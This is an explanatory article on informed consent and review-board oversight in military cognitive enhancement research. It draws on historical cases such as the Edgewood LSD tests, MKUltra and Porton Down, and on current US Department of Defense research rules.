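# Consent and Oversight in Military Cognitive Enhancement Experiments

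## What counts as a cognitive enhancement experiment in the military?

Military cognitive enhancement experiments are studies in which armed forces, or researchers they fund, test ways to improve the mental performance of healthy people, such as how long they stay alert, how fast they learn, or how much they remember. Armed forces have long tested drugs such as amphetamines for this purpose. In this century they have also turned to neurotechnology, meaning devices that record or alter the activity of the nervous system, and engineers increasingly use artificial intelligence to interpret the recordings and steer the devices. The intended users are service members, who have a duty to obey lawful orders, while research ethics assumes that participants can refuse a researcher's request.

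One military reason for the work is that prolonged operations degrade perception, thinking and emotional reserves, as described in *Neuroenhancement in Military Personnel* (2024), a report from NATO's Science and Technology Organization. The report also expects the demands on even the smallest units to grow. A newer reason, given in *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025), a primer from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, is that sensors, drones and AI systems now produce data faster than soldiers can absorb it, and some planners regard the human as the slowest part of the system.

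The use of such a device is an experiment when the aim is to learn systematically whether it works and what it does to people. The rules on research apply because of that aim. An army that issues a headset as equipment, or builds it into a training course, without trying to find out anything is not running an experiment.

### Treatment and enhancement

The usual line between therapy and enhancement comes from a 2003 report by the President's Council on Bioethics, a US advisory body. The council described therapy as treating people with known diseases, disabilities or impairments to restore them to a normal state, and enhancement as altering the normal workings of body and mind to improve on a person's native capacities. *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation* (Moreno, Gross and colleagues, 2022) adopts this distinction as a rule of thumb. *The Ethics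 of Biomedical Military Research* (Erler and Müller, 2021) applies it to soldiers, defining a military enhancement as one that either improves some function beyond what people consider normal or gives a soldier an ability that unenhanced humans lack.

Erler and Müller also exclude mere tools, such as a powered exoskeleton, which helps a soldier carry more but never becomes part of the body. A brain stimulator usually stays outside the skull too, but it counts because it changes how neurons behave inside the body. Erler and Müller do not insist on this distinction, and some cases are hard to classify this way. Myers (2026) reported in *Army pilots are trying virtual reality to stay more alert in flight* that the US Army's 101st Combat Aviation Brigade was trying out NeuroTrainer in October 2026. The product uses virtual reality to sharpen pilots' alertness. Its goal is plainly cognitive enhancement,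 but its method looks more like training, and all training changes the brain.

The same intervention can both treat and enhance, so Erler and Müller divide enhancements into three kinds. Therapeutic enhancements treat an illness or injury but leave the person better than normal, as when laser surgery gives a short-sighted person better than 20/20 vision. Preventive enhancements improve on normal function to ward off disease, as a vaccine does. Pure enhancements neither remedy nor prevent illness. The kind of enhancement affects how much risk is acceptable in a study. Many people hold that enhancement research should tolerate less risk than treatment research because healthy volunteers have more to lose, but Erler and Müller think this applies mainly to pure enhancements.

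Restoring alertness after sleep loss is the hardest case to classify as treatment or enhancement. *All Too Quiet on the Western Neuroenhancement Front* (Kamieński, 2026) reports that modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, replaced dextroamphetamine in 2017 as the pill some US aircrews take against fatigue. Big Think's *World's Militaries Race to Eliminate the Need for Sleep* noted that military researchers who tested modafinil wrote of wanting to "sustain", "maintain" or "restore" a "baseline". This resembles treatment because the drug restores a reduced capacity, but the pilot is not ill. Sleepiness after two nights awake is a healthy brain's normal response, and the ordinary remedy is sleep, which the mission schedule rules out. A pilot on modafinil is back to normal compared with a rested pilot, but is performing beyond normal compared with anyone else who has been awake for forty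 hours.

The U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (2021) used "optimization" for stimulants that help sleep-deprived soldiers and aviators, an effect for which it saw considerable evidence, and "enhancement" for attempts to raise performance further, where earlier results were mixed. These terms are reasonable for reporting results but a poor guide to ethics, because a study that only "restores" someone can seem to justify the risks people accept in medicine. Preventing fatigue doesn't count as preventing disease either, although fatigue causes fatal accidents and Slate's *The War on Sleep* (2013) traced the logic of enhancement to the wish to save those lives. Erler and Müller call an enhancement preventive only if it protects directly, and a crash that an alert pilot avoids is an indirect benefit, though they would still count it in the study's favour where researchers can reasonably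 predict it. A better test is the person's health rather than their performance, so a healthy person whose only trouble is a schedule that somebody else set is not a patient.

### Types of device

Neurotechnology can record brain activity, stimulate the brain, or link it to a machine, from either outside or inside the skull.

The most common recording device is the electroencephalogram, or EEG, which picks up the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It is cheap and portable enough to fit in a headband, helmet or headphones. *AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, 2026) reported that the US Air Force and the company Neurable are studying such headphones as a gauge of cognitive fitness. The EEG signal is weak because the skull and scalp lie in the way. Brain scanners give other kinds of information but remain expensive and hard to carry. To interpret EEG recordings,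 engineers train an AI program on many labelled examples until it can recognise patterns that go with, say, concentration or drowsiness. An EEG device does not itself change the brain, but its output can affect what happens to the wearer. Mantellassi and Madziwa list rest, stimulation and reassignment to another task as possible responses when a soldier's focus wanes.

Stimulation devices deliver energy to the brain or nerves. Electrical stimulation passes a current through the scalp, magnetic stimulation uses a magnetic field, and focused ultrasound uses sound waves. Other devices stimulate nerves outside the brain, mainly the vagus nerve, which runs from the brainstem down through the neck. None of these methods needs AI. The Halo Sport, a commercial headset that Navy SEALs reportedly tried at five sites, delivers current to the scalp without relying on any reading of the wearer's brain.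 When AI is used, it helps choose the place, strength and timing of the stimulation.

Implanted devices place electrodes on the surface of the brain, deep inside it, or in a nearby blood vessel. They get a clearer signal but require surgery, so DARPA, the US defence department's agency for speculative research, has looked for non-surgical methods for healthy troops. Implants often serve as brain-computer interfaces, systems that turn brain signals into commands or information for a machine and sometimes send signals back, although EEG caps can do this too. AI translates a pattern of firing neurons into the movement of a cursor or a drone. Removing an implant is a delicate operation, whereas a wearer can take a headset off. Erler and Müller warn against reading too much into that difference, since a reversible intervention can still have an irreversible side effect. Moreno and colleagues go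 further and suggest that a device worn on the skin may be functionally equivalent to an invasive one if it modifies cognition.

A closed-loop device measures brain activity, adjusts its own stimulation in response, and measures again, without a human decision each time. AI both recognises the state of the brain and controls how the device responds. Medicine already has a working example. In *Biomarker-Guided Brain Stimulation for Memory Loss*, researchers trained classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, to predict momentary lapses of memory in patients being monitored with implanted electrodes before epilepsy surgery. In later sessions, the classifiers controlled the stimulation. The team compared this with sham stimulation, and neither patients nor investigators knew which was being used.

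### Programmes and where they stand

Two DARPA programmes show the range of what the US military has tried to build. The Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology programme, N3, aimed to build a two-way brain-computer interface for able-bodied service members, with uses such as controlling drones and defending computer networks. DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019) announced funding for six teams, led by universities, companies and research institutes. According to DARPA's *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology*, the device had to read from and write to 16 separate channels within 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue, a cube about 2.5 millimetres on a side, in 50 milliseconds and without surgery.

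According to DARPA's *TNT Researchers Set Out to Advance Pace and Effectiveness of Cognitive Skills* (2017), work on Targeted Neuroplasticity Training (TNT) began that year and aimed to improve learning in healthy people. Researchers planned to stimulate a peripheral nerve at the right moments in a lesson so that the brain would release more of the chemicals, such as dopamine and acetylcholine, that strengthen connections between neurons. DARPA's *TNT* page lists foreign languages, marksmanship and cryptography as target skills.

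DARPA now lists both programmes as complete, meaning that the research has ended, not that troops wear the result. Kamieński, a security scholar who wants the United States and its allies to move faster, wrote in February 2026 that decades of experiments had yet to reach the battlefield, and that the same was probably true of China's programmes. DARPA's *SHINE* programme is still developing non-invasive therapy for injured brains and mentions a "potential for selective augmentation", so one project spans treatment and enhancement. Jordan's *AFRL neurotechnology partnership aims to accelerate learning* describes iNeuraLS, an Air Force Research Laboratory project that set out to speed up learning by closed-loop adjustment of the learner's mental state. The company Aptima is developing an AI-enabled helmet system to monitor helicopter pilots, and Bioethics Today's *When the Military Brain Merges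 with an AI-Neural Interface* predicted that the next stage would combine such monitoring with stimulation.

### The headset example

In a hypothetical study at that next stage, researchers invite the 120 soldiers of one company to try a closed-loop headset that records brain activity, detects lapses of attention, and stimulates the brain to correct them. The study runs over ten nights of short sleep. The soldiers are healthy, no surgery is involved, and the researchers hope to learn whether the headset keeps tired people attentive. By the criterion proposed above, this is an enhancement experiment, even if its sponsors prefer to speak of restoring alertness.

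Researchers need informed consent before a soldier takes part in an experiment. Bioethicists commonly divide informed consent into four parts: the person is capable of deciding, has been told what the intervention involves, understands it, and agrees voluntarily.

- **Information.** The researchers must disclose the purpose, the procedures, the foreseeable risks and the freedom to leave. For the headset that includes the fact that it adjusts itself, and who will see the record of each soldier's lapses. Military benefits belong here too, and Moreno and colleagues criticise a 2019 consent form for a US Army study of anti-fatigue drugs that offered little more than a general remark about possible operational uses.
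- **Understanding.** A soldier who signs in the belief that the headset is a proven cure for tiredness has received the information without taking it in.
- **Capacity.** The person must be able to weigh the decision. A rested adult soldier normally can. By the eighth night the study itself has worn down the judgement that the soldier would need in order to reconsider.
- **Voluntariness.** The agreement must be free of coercion, which means threatening to make someone worse off for refusing, and of undue influence, which means excessive reward, or authority or pressure that distorts judgement.

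Each part has to hold by itself. A flawless information sheet does nothing for a soldier who felt unable to decline.

Consent is one of two safeguards. The other is the review board, which must approve and monitor research on people. Americans call it an institutional review board, or IRB; in Britain the Ministry of Defence has its own research ethics committees. Before a study starts, the board checks whether the method is sound enough to justify exposing anyone to risk, whether the researchers have kept the risks down, whether the expected benefits outweigh the remaining risks, and whether the choice of participants and the consent procedure are fair. It can approve the study, demand changes or refuse, and it can halt a study that goes wrong. If the board finds the risk unjustified, the study does not go ahead, even if all 120 soldiers want the headset.

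Military command puts pressure on both safeguards, most directly on voluntariness. The chain of command, the line of superiors whose lawful orders a service member must obey, also shapes assignments, promotion and leave. Even without a threat, an invitation that a captain seems to favour can sound like an instruction, and in the company from the example, a soldier's refusal may be visible to the people who share their quarters and duties. Moreno and colleagues name rank disparity, fear of offending superiors and peer pressure as forces that can undermine a signed form. Sources disagree about how vulnerable service members are. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2018), a Washington think tank, called them an inherently vulnerable population, though it thought that proper procedures could meet the concern. Moreno and colleagues deny that they are vulnerable in the way that children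 or prisoners are. IEEE Brain's *Military and National Security Preamble* (2023) holds that the responsible agencies have an obligation to offer the most effective technology available to protect their people, but in a hierarchy, soldiers can easily feel obliged to accept such an offer.

Independent review is also under strain, though less visibly, because one defence department may pay for a military study, supply the participants, run the review board and use the finished device. Enhancement research makes independent review harder because the volunteer gets no medical benefit to offset the risk. As Moreno and colleagues point out, the board then has to weigh a medical risk to the individual against a military benefit to the force, which can't be measured in the same unit. They want military analysts to help prepare such studies, since a physician or a lay member can hardly judge how much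 a more attentive night watch is worth. The people who can judge it mostly work for the institution that wants the headset, so the board has to rely on that institution to assess the benefit.

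## How did earlier military experiments treat the people in them?

The best-documented military research in official inquiries concerned nerve agents, hallucinogens, radiation and vaccines rather than devices for improving cognition. It still bears on cognitive enhancement because the people in it, like the 120 soldiers with the headset, were healthy, under orders, and invited by their own service to accept a risk for a military purpose. Some of the studies also measured how well soldiers could think, but with drugs that researchers expected to impair their thinking. In its overview *Human Experimentation* (1994), GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, identified hundreds of experiments on hundreds of thousands of people during the Second World War and the Cold War, and warned that the exact numbers may never be known.

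### The Nuremberg Code and the Wilson memorandum

The modern rule on consent comes from the trial of German doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. In the summer of 1946 Andrew Ivy, an American physiologist, went to Germany to help the prosecutors. He found them "somewhat confused" about the ethics and law of experiments on people, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton appointed in 1994 to investigate government radiation research. Ivy drafted rules, the American Medical Association adopted a shorter version that December, and the judges used much of the wording in their judgment of August 1947. The resulting ten principles are the Nuremberg Code. Under the first, consent is absolutely essential, and it counts only if the person has the legal capacity to give it, is free of force, fraud, deceit and duress, and knows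 enough about the experiment to make an enlightened decision.

On 26 February 1953 the US Secretary of Defense, Charles E. Wilson, made the Nuremberg Code military policy through the Department of Defense's *Use of Human Volunteers in Experimental Research* (1953), a memorandum to the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Wilson copied the Code almost word for word and in places went further. Consent had to be written and witnessed. Researchers had to use as few volunteers as the purpose allowed, and could never use prisoners of war. Wilson dropped the Code's possible exception for deadly experiments in which the physicians themselves served as subjects. The head of the service had to approve each experiment and the person in charge of it in writing, and inform the Secretary of Defense.

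The memorandum would not have permitted much of what followed, but it had three weaknesses. It covered only research on defence against atomic, biological and chemical weapons. The head of the service that wanted the results approved each experiment, so no outsider had a say. The department also kept the memorandum top secret until August 1975, so soldiers could not invoke the rule that protected them.

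### Edgewood Arsenal

The largest programme that fell under the memorandum ran from 1955 to 1975 at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, the Army's centre for chemical warfare research. According to the National Research Council's *Possible Long-Term Health Effects of Short-Term Exposure to Chemical Agents* (1985), 6,720 soldiers volunteered and 4,826 of them received an experimental chemical. The rest took placebos or did performance tests without exposure. The Department of Defense's *Edgewood Arsenal Chemical Agent Exposure Studies* (2015) states that the purpose was to protect troops from chemical attack. Researchers tested nerve agents and their antidotes, hallucinogens, irritants and blistering agents, and recorded the men's mental and physical performance afterwards.

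The LSD tests are the best documented because of a Senate investigation of the intelligence agencies in the mid-1970s. The Senate Select Committee's *Testing And Use Of Chemical And Biological Agents By The Intelligence Community* reports that, beginning in 1955, the Army gave LSD to more than 1,000 soldiers who had volunteered for chemical warfare research, then tested whether they could still function as soldiers. Because these tests showed little about groups, Edgewood staff also gave the drug to troops at Fort Bragg in 1958 and Fort Benning in 1960 to see whether it would disrupt a unit. The Department of Defense's *Field Testing of Hallucinogenic Agents* (2015) maintains that all the participants in those two field tests volunteered and that medical staff watched them closely.

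From 1958 the Army's interest shifted to interrogation, and another 95 volunteers received LSD. Researchers gave some of them the drug secretly at a simulated social reception. They questioned others with a polygraph or shut them in isolation chambers. The men at the reception had volunteered for a programme, but they did not know the purpose or nature of the test, so they had not consented to it.

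Volunteers signed a form before receiving LSD, but it did not name the drug or describe its medical and psychological risks. They acknowledged only that "transitory discomfort" might occur and that they must rely on the supervising physician's skill and wisdom. The Senate committee concluded that people without full knowledge of the hazards were volunteers in name only. Volunteers could ask to stop if they felt unable to go on, but the committee pointed out that the experiment itself limited their ability to ask and the researchers' ability to comply, since a doctor cannot end an LSD experience on demand. The short nights in the headset study would create a milder form of this difficulty.

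In the last phase, in 1961 and 1962, special Army teams in Europe and the Far East gave LSD to people under interrogation without their knowledge or consent. The committee gives their number as both 16 and 17. Most were foreigners whom the Army suspected of espionage or drug dealing, but one was an American soldier who had confessed to stealing classified documents. He showed symptoms of severe paranoia, and the interrogators threatened to prolong his state indefinitely, "even to a permanent condition of insanity". Their report listed the value of that threat among its findings. The interrogations meet the definition of research used here because the Army planned them as field experiments and wrote up the results.

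An Army staff study of October 1959 had argued for the field tests. It said the stakes in intelligence work might permit "a more tolerant interpretation of moral-ethical values", though not of legal limits. It added that anyone who sued for injury would have to prove that LSD had caused it, and that proper security could conceal the drug's use. Planners who expected secrecy to defeat injury claims had little reason to be careful.

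It is uncertain how much lasting harm the Edgewood volunteers suffered. In the 1980s, at the Army's request, the National Research Council sent a questionnaire to those it could trace, and 82% of the men who received it replied. Almost 90% of those who had taken nerve agents, hallucinogens or related drugs reported no health problems connected with the tests, and their answers did not differ significantly from those of the comparison groups. In hospital records, however, men who had received LSD had significantly more admissions for disorders of the nervous system and sense organs. Men who had received anticholinesterases, the class that includes nerve agents, had slightly more admissions for cancer at veterans' hospitals. The numbers were small, and illness did not increase with dose.

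The council cautioned that "only large effects were likely to be uncovered". One reason, the National Academies explained, was that researchers had given the active chemicals to the healthiest men and used the less healthy as controls. A man harmed by a drug could therefore have looked no less healthy than the controls. In its 2015 summary for veterans, the Department of Defense wrote that the study had detected no significant long-term health effects, but left out the council's caution.

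At least one person died in Army-funded research. Harold Blauer, a patient at the New York State Psychiatric Institute, died on 8 January 1953 after an injection of a synthetic relative of mescaline, given under a contract with the Army Chemical Corps. A 1975 Army inquiry attributed his death directly to the drug.

### The CIA's MKUltra

MKUltra, which popular accounts often confuse with the Edgewood tests, was a Central Intelligence Agency programme. The agency's director approved it in April 1953 to study ways of controlling human behaviour. At a centre in Lexington, Kentucky, imprisoned drug offenders who volunteered for hallucinogen tests received the drug they were addicted to as a reward. Elsewhere, narcotics officers working for the CIA secretly gave LSD to people who did not know they were being tested, with no medical screening and no doctor present. The agency halted that project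 after an internal inspector discovered it in 1963. In 1973 CIA staff destroyed the programme's records, which made it impossible to find and help many of the people involved.

The Army and the CIA sometimes worked together. A Department of Defense memorandum on its own drug research describes a project from 1967 to 1973 that they apparently funded jointly. More often they hid their work from each other, which affected the people in the tests. Frank Olson, a civilian scientist employed by the Army, died in 1953, days after the CIA gave him LSD without his knowledge. The CIA did not tell the Army's planners how he had died, and their 1959 staff study reported that LSD had not caused a single case of lasting ill effect. The Senate Select Committee thought the Army might never have begun its field tests if it had known how Olson died.

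According to the Army's 1975 *Statement Before the Investigations Subcommittee House Armed Services*, a presidential commission's disclosure of Olson's death helped to prompt an investigation by the Army's inspector general. On 21 July 1975 the Acting Secretary of the Army ordered the investigation and suspended all Army testing on people.

### Why the memorandum did not protect people

The inspector general's staff found that the Army had rarely defied the 1953 rules openly, according to a summary of their report in the Institute of Medicine's *Veterans at Risk* (1993). In June 1953 the Army turned Wilson's policy into its own instruction, which required the Secretary of the Army to approve every project but did not specify which activities counted as experiments. The inspectors called this a loophole that allowed "selective compliance".

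In August 1953 the Army sent seven projects for approval, but it did not send Operation TOP HAT. In that operation, Chemical Corps personnel at Fort McClellan, Alabama, took part in tests of methods for removing biological agents, mustard gas and nerve gas. The men had not volunteered and received no explanation. The Army justified this by saying that the operation was a local field exercise and so part of their ordinary duty.

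Officials approved other projects with little information about them. Researchers asked to test a class of drugs without naming the drug or the dose. Officials approved one proposal, to study how nerve gas stays in the lungs, after a cursory review, although it did not list the agents. When stronger nerve agents arrived in 1957, researchers treated the new tests as extensions of projects that officials had approved years before. In 1959 the Secretary of the Army, Wilber Brucker, gave blanket approval to all work with "non-lethal incapacitating agents", and after that officials had no reason to review individual studies of that kind before they began.

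The Senate Select Committee found that the Army submitted its first plan for LSD tests at field stations to the Secretary in April 1956. The committee found no written authorisation and no evidence that the Secretary had reviewed the plan, yet the Chief of Staff authorised the tests within a month. Later LSD research relied on that authorisation. The Army's intelligence chief approved the LSD interrogations in Europe and the Far East orally during a briefing.

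The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that senior defence and atomic energy officials had discussed requirements for human experiments from the first years of the Cold War, so ignorance at the top does not explain the lapses. Ignorance is more plausible at lower levels. The inspectors' main conclusion was that secrecy about the projects, and even about the guidelines, left room for misunderstanding, lack of knowledge and outright disregard. They could not show how much each contributed, and a researcher who had never seen the policy would have left much the same records as one who chose to ignore it.

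Reform came slowly and was still incomplete in July 1974, when the U.S. Army's *Use of Volunteers as Subjects of Research* moved final approval of research on volunteers to the Surgeon General, the Army's senior doctor. It exempted research on nuclear and chemical warfare agents, the work that most needed further review. It also gave the chain of command a formal role in finding subjects by instructing major commanders to help recruit active-duty volunteers.

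### Troops at the atomic bomb tests

TOP HAT was a small exercise, but the same reasoning, that activities done as duty were not research, also covered the atmospheric nuclear tests. About 220,000 military and civilian participants from the defence department were present at those tests between the 1940s and the early 1960s. Most were there to train, support the tests or observe them, but some also provided data.

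*The Bomb Tests*, part of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' 1995 report, reviewed six activities at the test sites that would now count as research on people. Officials at the time clearly treated only two of them that way. In one, officers volunteered for experiments on the effects of an atomic explosion. The other examined flashblindness, the temporary loss of sight after an intense flash. The remaining activities included psychological studies of how troops reacted to a nuclear detonation, the closest the bomb tests came to research on cognition. Soldiers in such studies had no chance to refuse because no one had told them they were part of research.

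According to the Nuclear Museum's summary, the committee concluded more broadly that many subjects, including veterans of the bomb tests, did not know they were taking part in experiments and so could not have consented. Evidence of harm came late and remains contested. In 1977 the US Center for Disease Control noted more leukaemia than expected among some 3,200 soldiers who had been present at Smoky, a 1957 explosion. The government has denied some veterans' claims, saying their radiation doses were safe.

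This category matters for neurotechnology. A commander who hands out headsets in a training course and keeps the recordings for later analysis is in much the same position as the officers at the test sites, and can describe the exercise in the same terms.

### Porton Down and the death of Ronald Maddison

Britain's chemical warfare station at Porton Down, in Wiltshire, tested agents on service members throughout the same period. On 6 May 1953, ten weeks after Wilson signed his memorandum, scientists there dripped 200 milligrams of the nerve agent sarin onto cloth on the forearm of Ronald Maddison, a 20-year-old leading aircraftman in the Royal Air Force, to study how it passed through clothing and skin. He collapsed and died the same day. Days earlier, a larger dose had put another volunteer into a coma, and the scientists had responded by lowering the maximum dose but continuing the tests.

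Former volunteers have testified that recruiters led them to believe the research concerned the common cold. Volunteers also received extra pay and leave. It is harder to establish whether Maddison believed the same, because the state kept the case out of public view for decades. The first inquest, in 1953, was held in private and recorded a death by misadventure. After a police investigation of the Porton Down tests, the High Court set that verdict aside, and in November 2004 a second inquest jury found that Maddison had been unlawfully killed.

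The Ministry of Defence challenged the verdict, then accepted it in 2006 on the ground of gross negligence. Gross negligence concerns how carelessly the scientists ran the test, and the agreement left open whether Maddison's consent was valid. Careless testing and invalid consent are separate failures, since even a fully informed volunteer could have died from the same dose.

### Israel's Omer-2 trial

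Research ethics had changed a great deal by the time of Omer-2, an Israeli anthrax vaccine trial that ran from the late 1990s to 2006 and enrolled 716 soldiers. Omer-2 asked for volunteers, who signed consent forms, while the American anthrax vaccine programme gave a licensed product under orders. Some of the Omer-2 volunteers later complained of lasting health problems.

An Israel Medical Association panel, whose conclusions became public in 2009, questioned whether the army had needed the trial and criticised the information soldiers had received about the vaccine and its possible side effects. Israel's defence establishment rejected much of the criticism and pointed to the approvals the trial had obtained. Omer-2 is a milder case than Edgewood or Porton Down, since nobody hid that an experiment was taking place, and the link between the vaccine and the soldiers' complaints remains in dispute.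 It is also more relevant to current research, because it had the forms and approvals whose absence explains much of what went wrong in earlier experiments. Moreno and colleagues attribute today's special protections for service members to the "checkered history" of military medical experiments.

### How consent failed

**False information.** Edgewood's form left out information, while recruiters for the American mustard gas trials of the Second World War gave men false information. Many of the men thought they had volunteered to test summer clothing, so they had not consented to the actual experiment. Texas Public Radio reported that the Edgewood soldiers were told they would suffer no long-term effects. The researchers had no basis for that promise, because they had not expected such effects or designed the tests to find them.

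The men in the mustard gas trials could earn extra leave, as could the volunteers at Porton Down. Leave is easy for an army to grant, means a great deal to a young recruit, and comes only from the chain of command. A modest reward need not invalidate consent, since someone who knows he will be exposed to sarin may still decide that the reward is worth the risk. In these cases the reward undermined consent in combination with false information, because a few days off seems fair to a man who thinks he is only testing a shirt.

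Edgewood's LSD volunteers in the intelligence tests signed a security statement as well as a consent form. They promised not to reveal the intelligence service's interest in the programme without authorisation, and could be punished under military law if they did. The Senate Select Committee noted that a man with after-effects might therefore have been unable to seek medical help at once. He also could not ask a family doctor beforehand whether taking part was wise, or discuss the tests with earlier volunteers.

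GAO's *Review of the U.S. Army's Use of Volunteers in Research Experiments* (1984) reported that the Edgewood volunteers' official medical records had not mentioned the experiments or the chemicals. The Army began to correct this in June 1980, a quarter of a century after the programme started. Even then, many men learned little. The Department of Veterans Affairs (2013) explained that its letters to former subjects did not name the agents because there were more than 140 of them and they were complex. *National Academy of Sciences Finds Gaps in Army's Study* (Stolz, 2018) reports that the Army notified former subjects of possible long-term effects only after a court injunction required it.

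The Army's consent documents had improved by 1984. The GAO read the written explanations for 104 experiments then under way and found that all of them covered the basic elements of informed consent and named any substance the volunteer would receive. It did not check whether the volunteers were fully informed. Two committees usually reviewed each proposal, and the higher committee's 12 members had to include at least one person from outside the Army.

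## What must happen before a service member joins a trial today?

By 1984 the Army's consent forms covered the basic points, but a complete form does not show how a soldier came to sign it. Current US rules also try to govern how consent is obtained. The Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects, sets general duties for researchers employed or funded by participating agencies. Instruction 3216.02, the defence department's own rules, adds protections for service members.

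The department reissued the instruction in April 2020, replacing the November 2011 version that papers on military research often still describe. Change 1, in June 2022, covered research on human embryos. Change 2 took effect on 25 July 2025, and as of September 2026 the official list, the Department of War's *DoW Instructions* (the department's new name), showed no later change. Change 2 seems to have kept the protections for service members. Michigan State University's *MSU HRPP Manual Section 2-2-A*, a guide for researchers that cites Change 2, gives them in nearly the same words as the Department of the Air Force's *Protection of Human Subjects and Adherence to Ethical Standards* (2024), which reprints the Change 1 text and adds the Air Force's own requirements. The manual's rule on choosing participants has "sex" where the older text has "gender", which may come from Change 2 or only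 from the university's phrasing.

### Reviews and approvals

If a university designs the headset study with an Army grant, the instruction applies as long as the study counts as research on people, which some military testing does not. It would apply even if a company paid for everything and the Army only lent a building or gave the researchers access to soldiers, because the department treats such help as support. A university that ignores the rules can lose its funding, and the department may contact the publishers of articles that refer to the research.

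The university must document a review of scientific merit before the study begins. For the headset study, reviewers would want to know whether 120 soldiers are enough to detect an effect, whether a sham device gives a fair comparison, and whether a deployment could cut the ten nights short. When the department conducts the study, Michigan State University expects the board to consider whether the researchers can finish it, and allows the board to rely on outside experts.

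The Air Force adds a check for AI. Every study on people that it conducts or supports with AI-enabled tools must comply with the defence department's ethical principles for AI, under which systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Researchers must describe how they meet each principle, and any required scientific review must record whether they have applied the principles appropriately. For a closed-loop headset, the most concrete principle is "governable", which means people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Air Force grades its requirements by who may waive them. Compliance with the principles is in the strictest grade, but the written description and the scientific check are in the loosest, which weakens the safeguard. An Army study wouldn't need the description or the scientific check.

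A review board must also approve the proposal. Under the Common Rule, a board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and a person with no other tie to the institution, although the institution usually appoints the members. The board must weigh the study's method, risks, benefits and choice of participants. It must also make sure that researchers monitor incoming data for signs of harm, protect privacy, and add safeguards for anyone likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence. Under the regulation, boards should not count the long-range effects of applying the results among a study's risks. In the headset case, this excludes the possibility that a successful trial could lead the Army to order everyone to wear the device, which soldiers may care about a great deal.

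The board must also decide whether the study exceeds minimal risk, meaning the risk of ordinary daily life or routine examinations. Instruction 3216.02 excludes the dangers of military duty from that comparison, so researchers can't argue that ten short nights are minimal risk because infantry soldiers already lose sleep on exercises. A board would probably place the headset study above minimal risk because it combines sleep loss with brain stimulation. It might well rate a version that only records EEG from rested soldiers as minimal risk, and some of the protections for service members would then no longer apply.

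After the board approves, the university sends the file to the department's human research protection official, a federal employee who checks that the study complies with the department's rules. The file contains the board's approval, the protocol, proof that the main researchers have trained in research ethics, and the university's registration numbers. If one of the department's own boards approved the study, that approval counts as the official's review. Studies in foreign countries and classified studies usually need a further review at a higher level.

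Large-scale genetic studies of service members also need further review, and the rules treat genetic data differently from brain data. The department regards disclosure of its personnel's genomic data as a possible national security threat, so it requires a security review and a certificate of confidentiality, which bars researchers from giving identifiable information to people unconnected with the research, with some exceptions. The Department of the Air Force considers such a study riskier if it recruits entire units, and places samples of 50 to 500 people in the middle of its risk scale.

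The headset study recruits an entire company of 120 soldiers and records when each one's attention fails. Those records would interest an adversary at least as much as genomic data would, yet the instruction has a section on genomic data and none on neural data. The researchers may still request a certificate of confidentiality, and they should, because it ought to keep the recordings from the soldiers' captain as well as from strangers.

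Finally, the lead researcher must get approval from the command or from the relevant component, a major part of the department such as the Army. The Air Force wants this approval in writing. If the study takes place on a base, the command or component responsible for the base must also agree. A colonel who approves the study gives the researchers access to a company but cannot volunteer its members. Still, soldiers who hear about the study can assume from this approval that their superiors do not object to it, and perhaps that they want it to succeed.

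### Recruitment

Military and civilian supervisors, officers and others in the chain of command may not influence their subordinates to take part, attend their recruitment sessions or be present while researchers obtain their consent. Superiors who want to volunteer can attend a separate session. These bans apply at every level of risk, but Duke University Health System's *Research Supported by a Department of Defense (DoD) Component* (2026) forbids unit officers and sergeants to influence their subordinates only where the research exceeds minimal risk. The same policy requires compliance with the DoD instruction, but a researcher who read only its paragraph on undue influence could wrongly conclude that the ban on influence doesn't cover minimal-risk studies.

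A ban on influence is harder to enforce than a ban on attendance, because anyone in the room can see whether the captain is there, but a captain can make a preference known in a passing remark days earlier. The rule also covers only the soldiers' own superiors, so a uniformed major from an Army laboratory who is outside their chain of command may ask a group of privates in person to sign.

When researchers recruit service members in a group for a study above minimal risk, the review board must appoint an ombudsperson who is not on the research team and has no conflict of interest. The ombudsperson must attend the recruitment and check that the researchers explain that participation is voluntary, and that what they tell the service members matches the script and materials the board approved, including anything shown on a screen. The ombudsperson "should", rather than "must", be available afterwards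 to hear concerns.

The researchers could go ahead without an ombudsperson if they approached the 120 soldiers one at a time, or if the board rated the study as minimal risk. One-to-one recruitment spares a soldier from refusing in front of the whole company, but nobody else is there to notice if a researcher presses too hard. The instruction doesn't require the ombudsperson to come from outside the soldiers' unit, whereas Duke University Health System does. Duke's rule is better, because a private might hesitate to confide in a lieutenant from the next platoon, even one with no stake in the research.

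The department also bars service members from being paid for taking part in research while on duty, apart from exceptions linked to a law on paying blood donors. The headset study takes place on duty nights, so the soldiers would earn nothing extra, and those who agree would do so for other reasons, such as curiosity, loyalty to the unit or a wish to please. The rule removes one source of undue influence, though it is unclear whether extra leave, which volunteers at Porton Down received as a reward, counts as compensation under it.

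The US armed forces accept recruits at 17 with a parent's permission. Under the instruction, service members under 18 count as adults in research, so a 17-year-old private can agree to wear the headset without asking a parent. The board must then consider carefully how the researchers recruit such a person and whether the study needs anyone of that age.

### The consent form

The Common Rule requires researchers to begin the consent form with a short summary of the key points. They must describe the study's purpose, length, procedures, risks and benefits, any alternatives, and how far they will keep records confidential. They must also say whether later studies may use participants' data once the researchers have removed the names. If the study poses more than minimal risk, they must explain what treatment or compensation, if any, is available for injuries. They must tell people that they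 can refuse or leave at any time without penalty or loss of benefits to which they are otherwise entitled. They must also give people enough opportunity to consider the decision, in conditions that minimize coercion and undue influence.

For military research, the consent form must disclose that the department is funding the study and that its representatives may inspect the research records. The researchers must describe any risk to a service member's fitness for duty, and the instruction lists health, availability for work and a data breach as examples. Where it applies, they must also warn that taking part could lead to the loss of a security clearance, a credential, or some other privileged access or duty.

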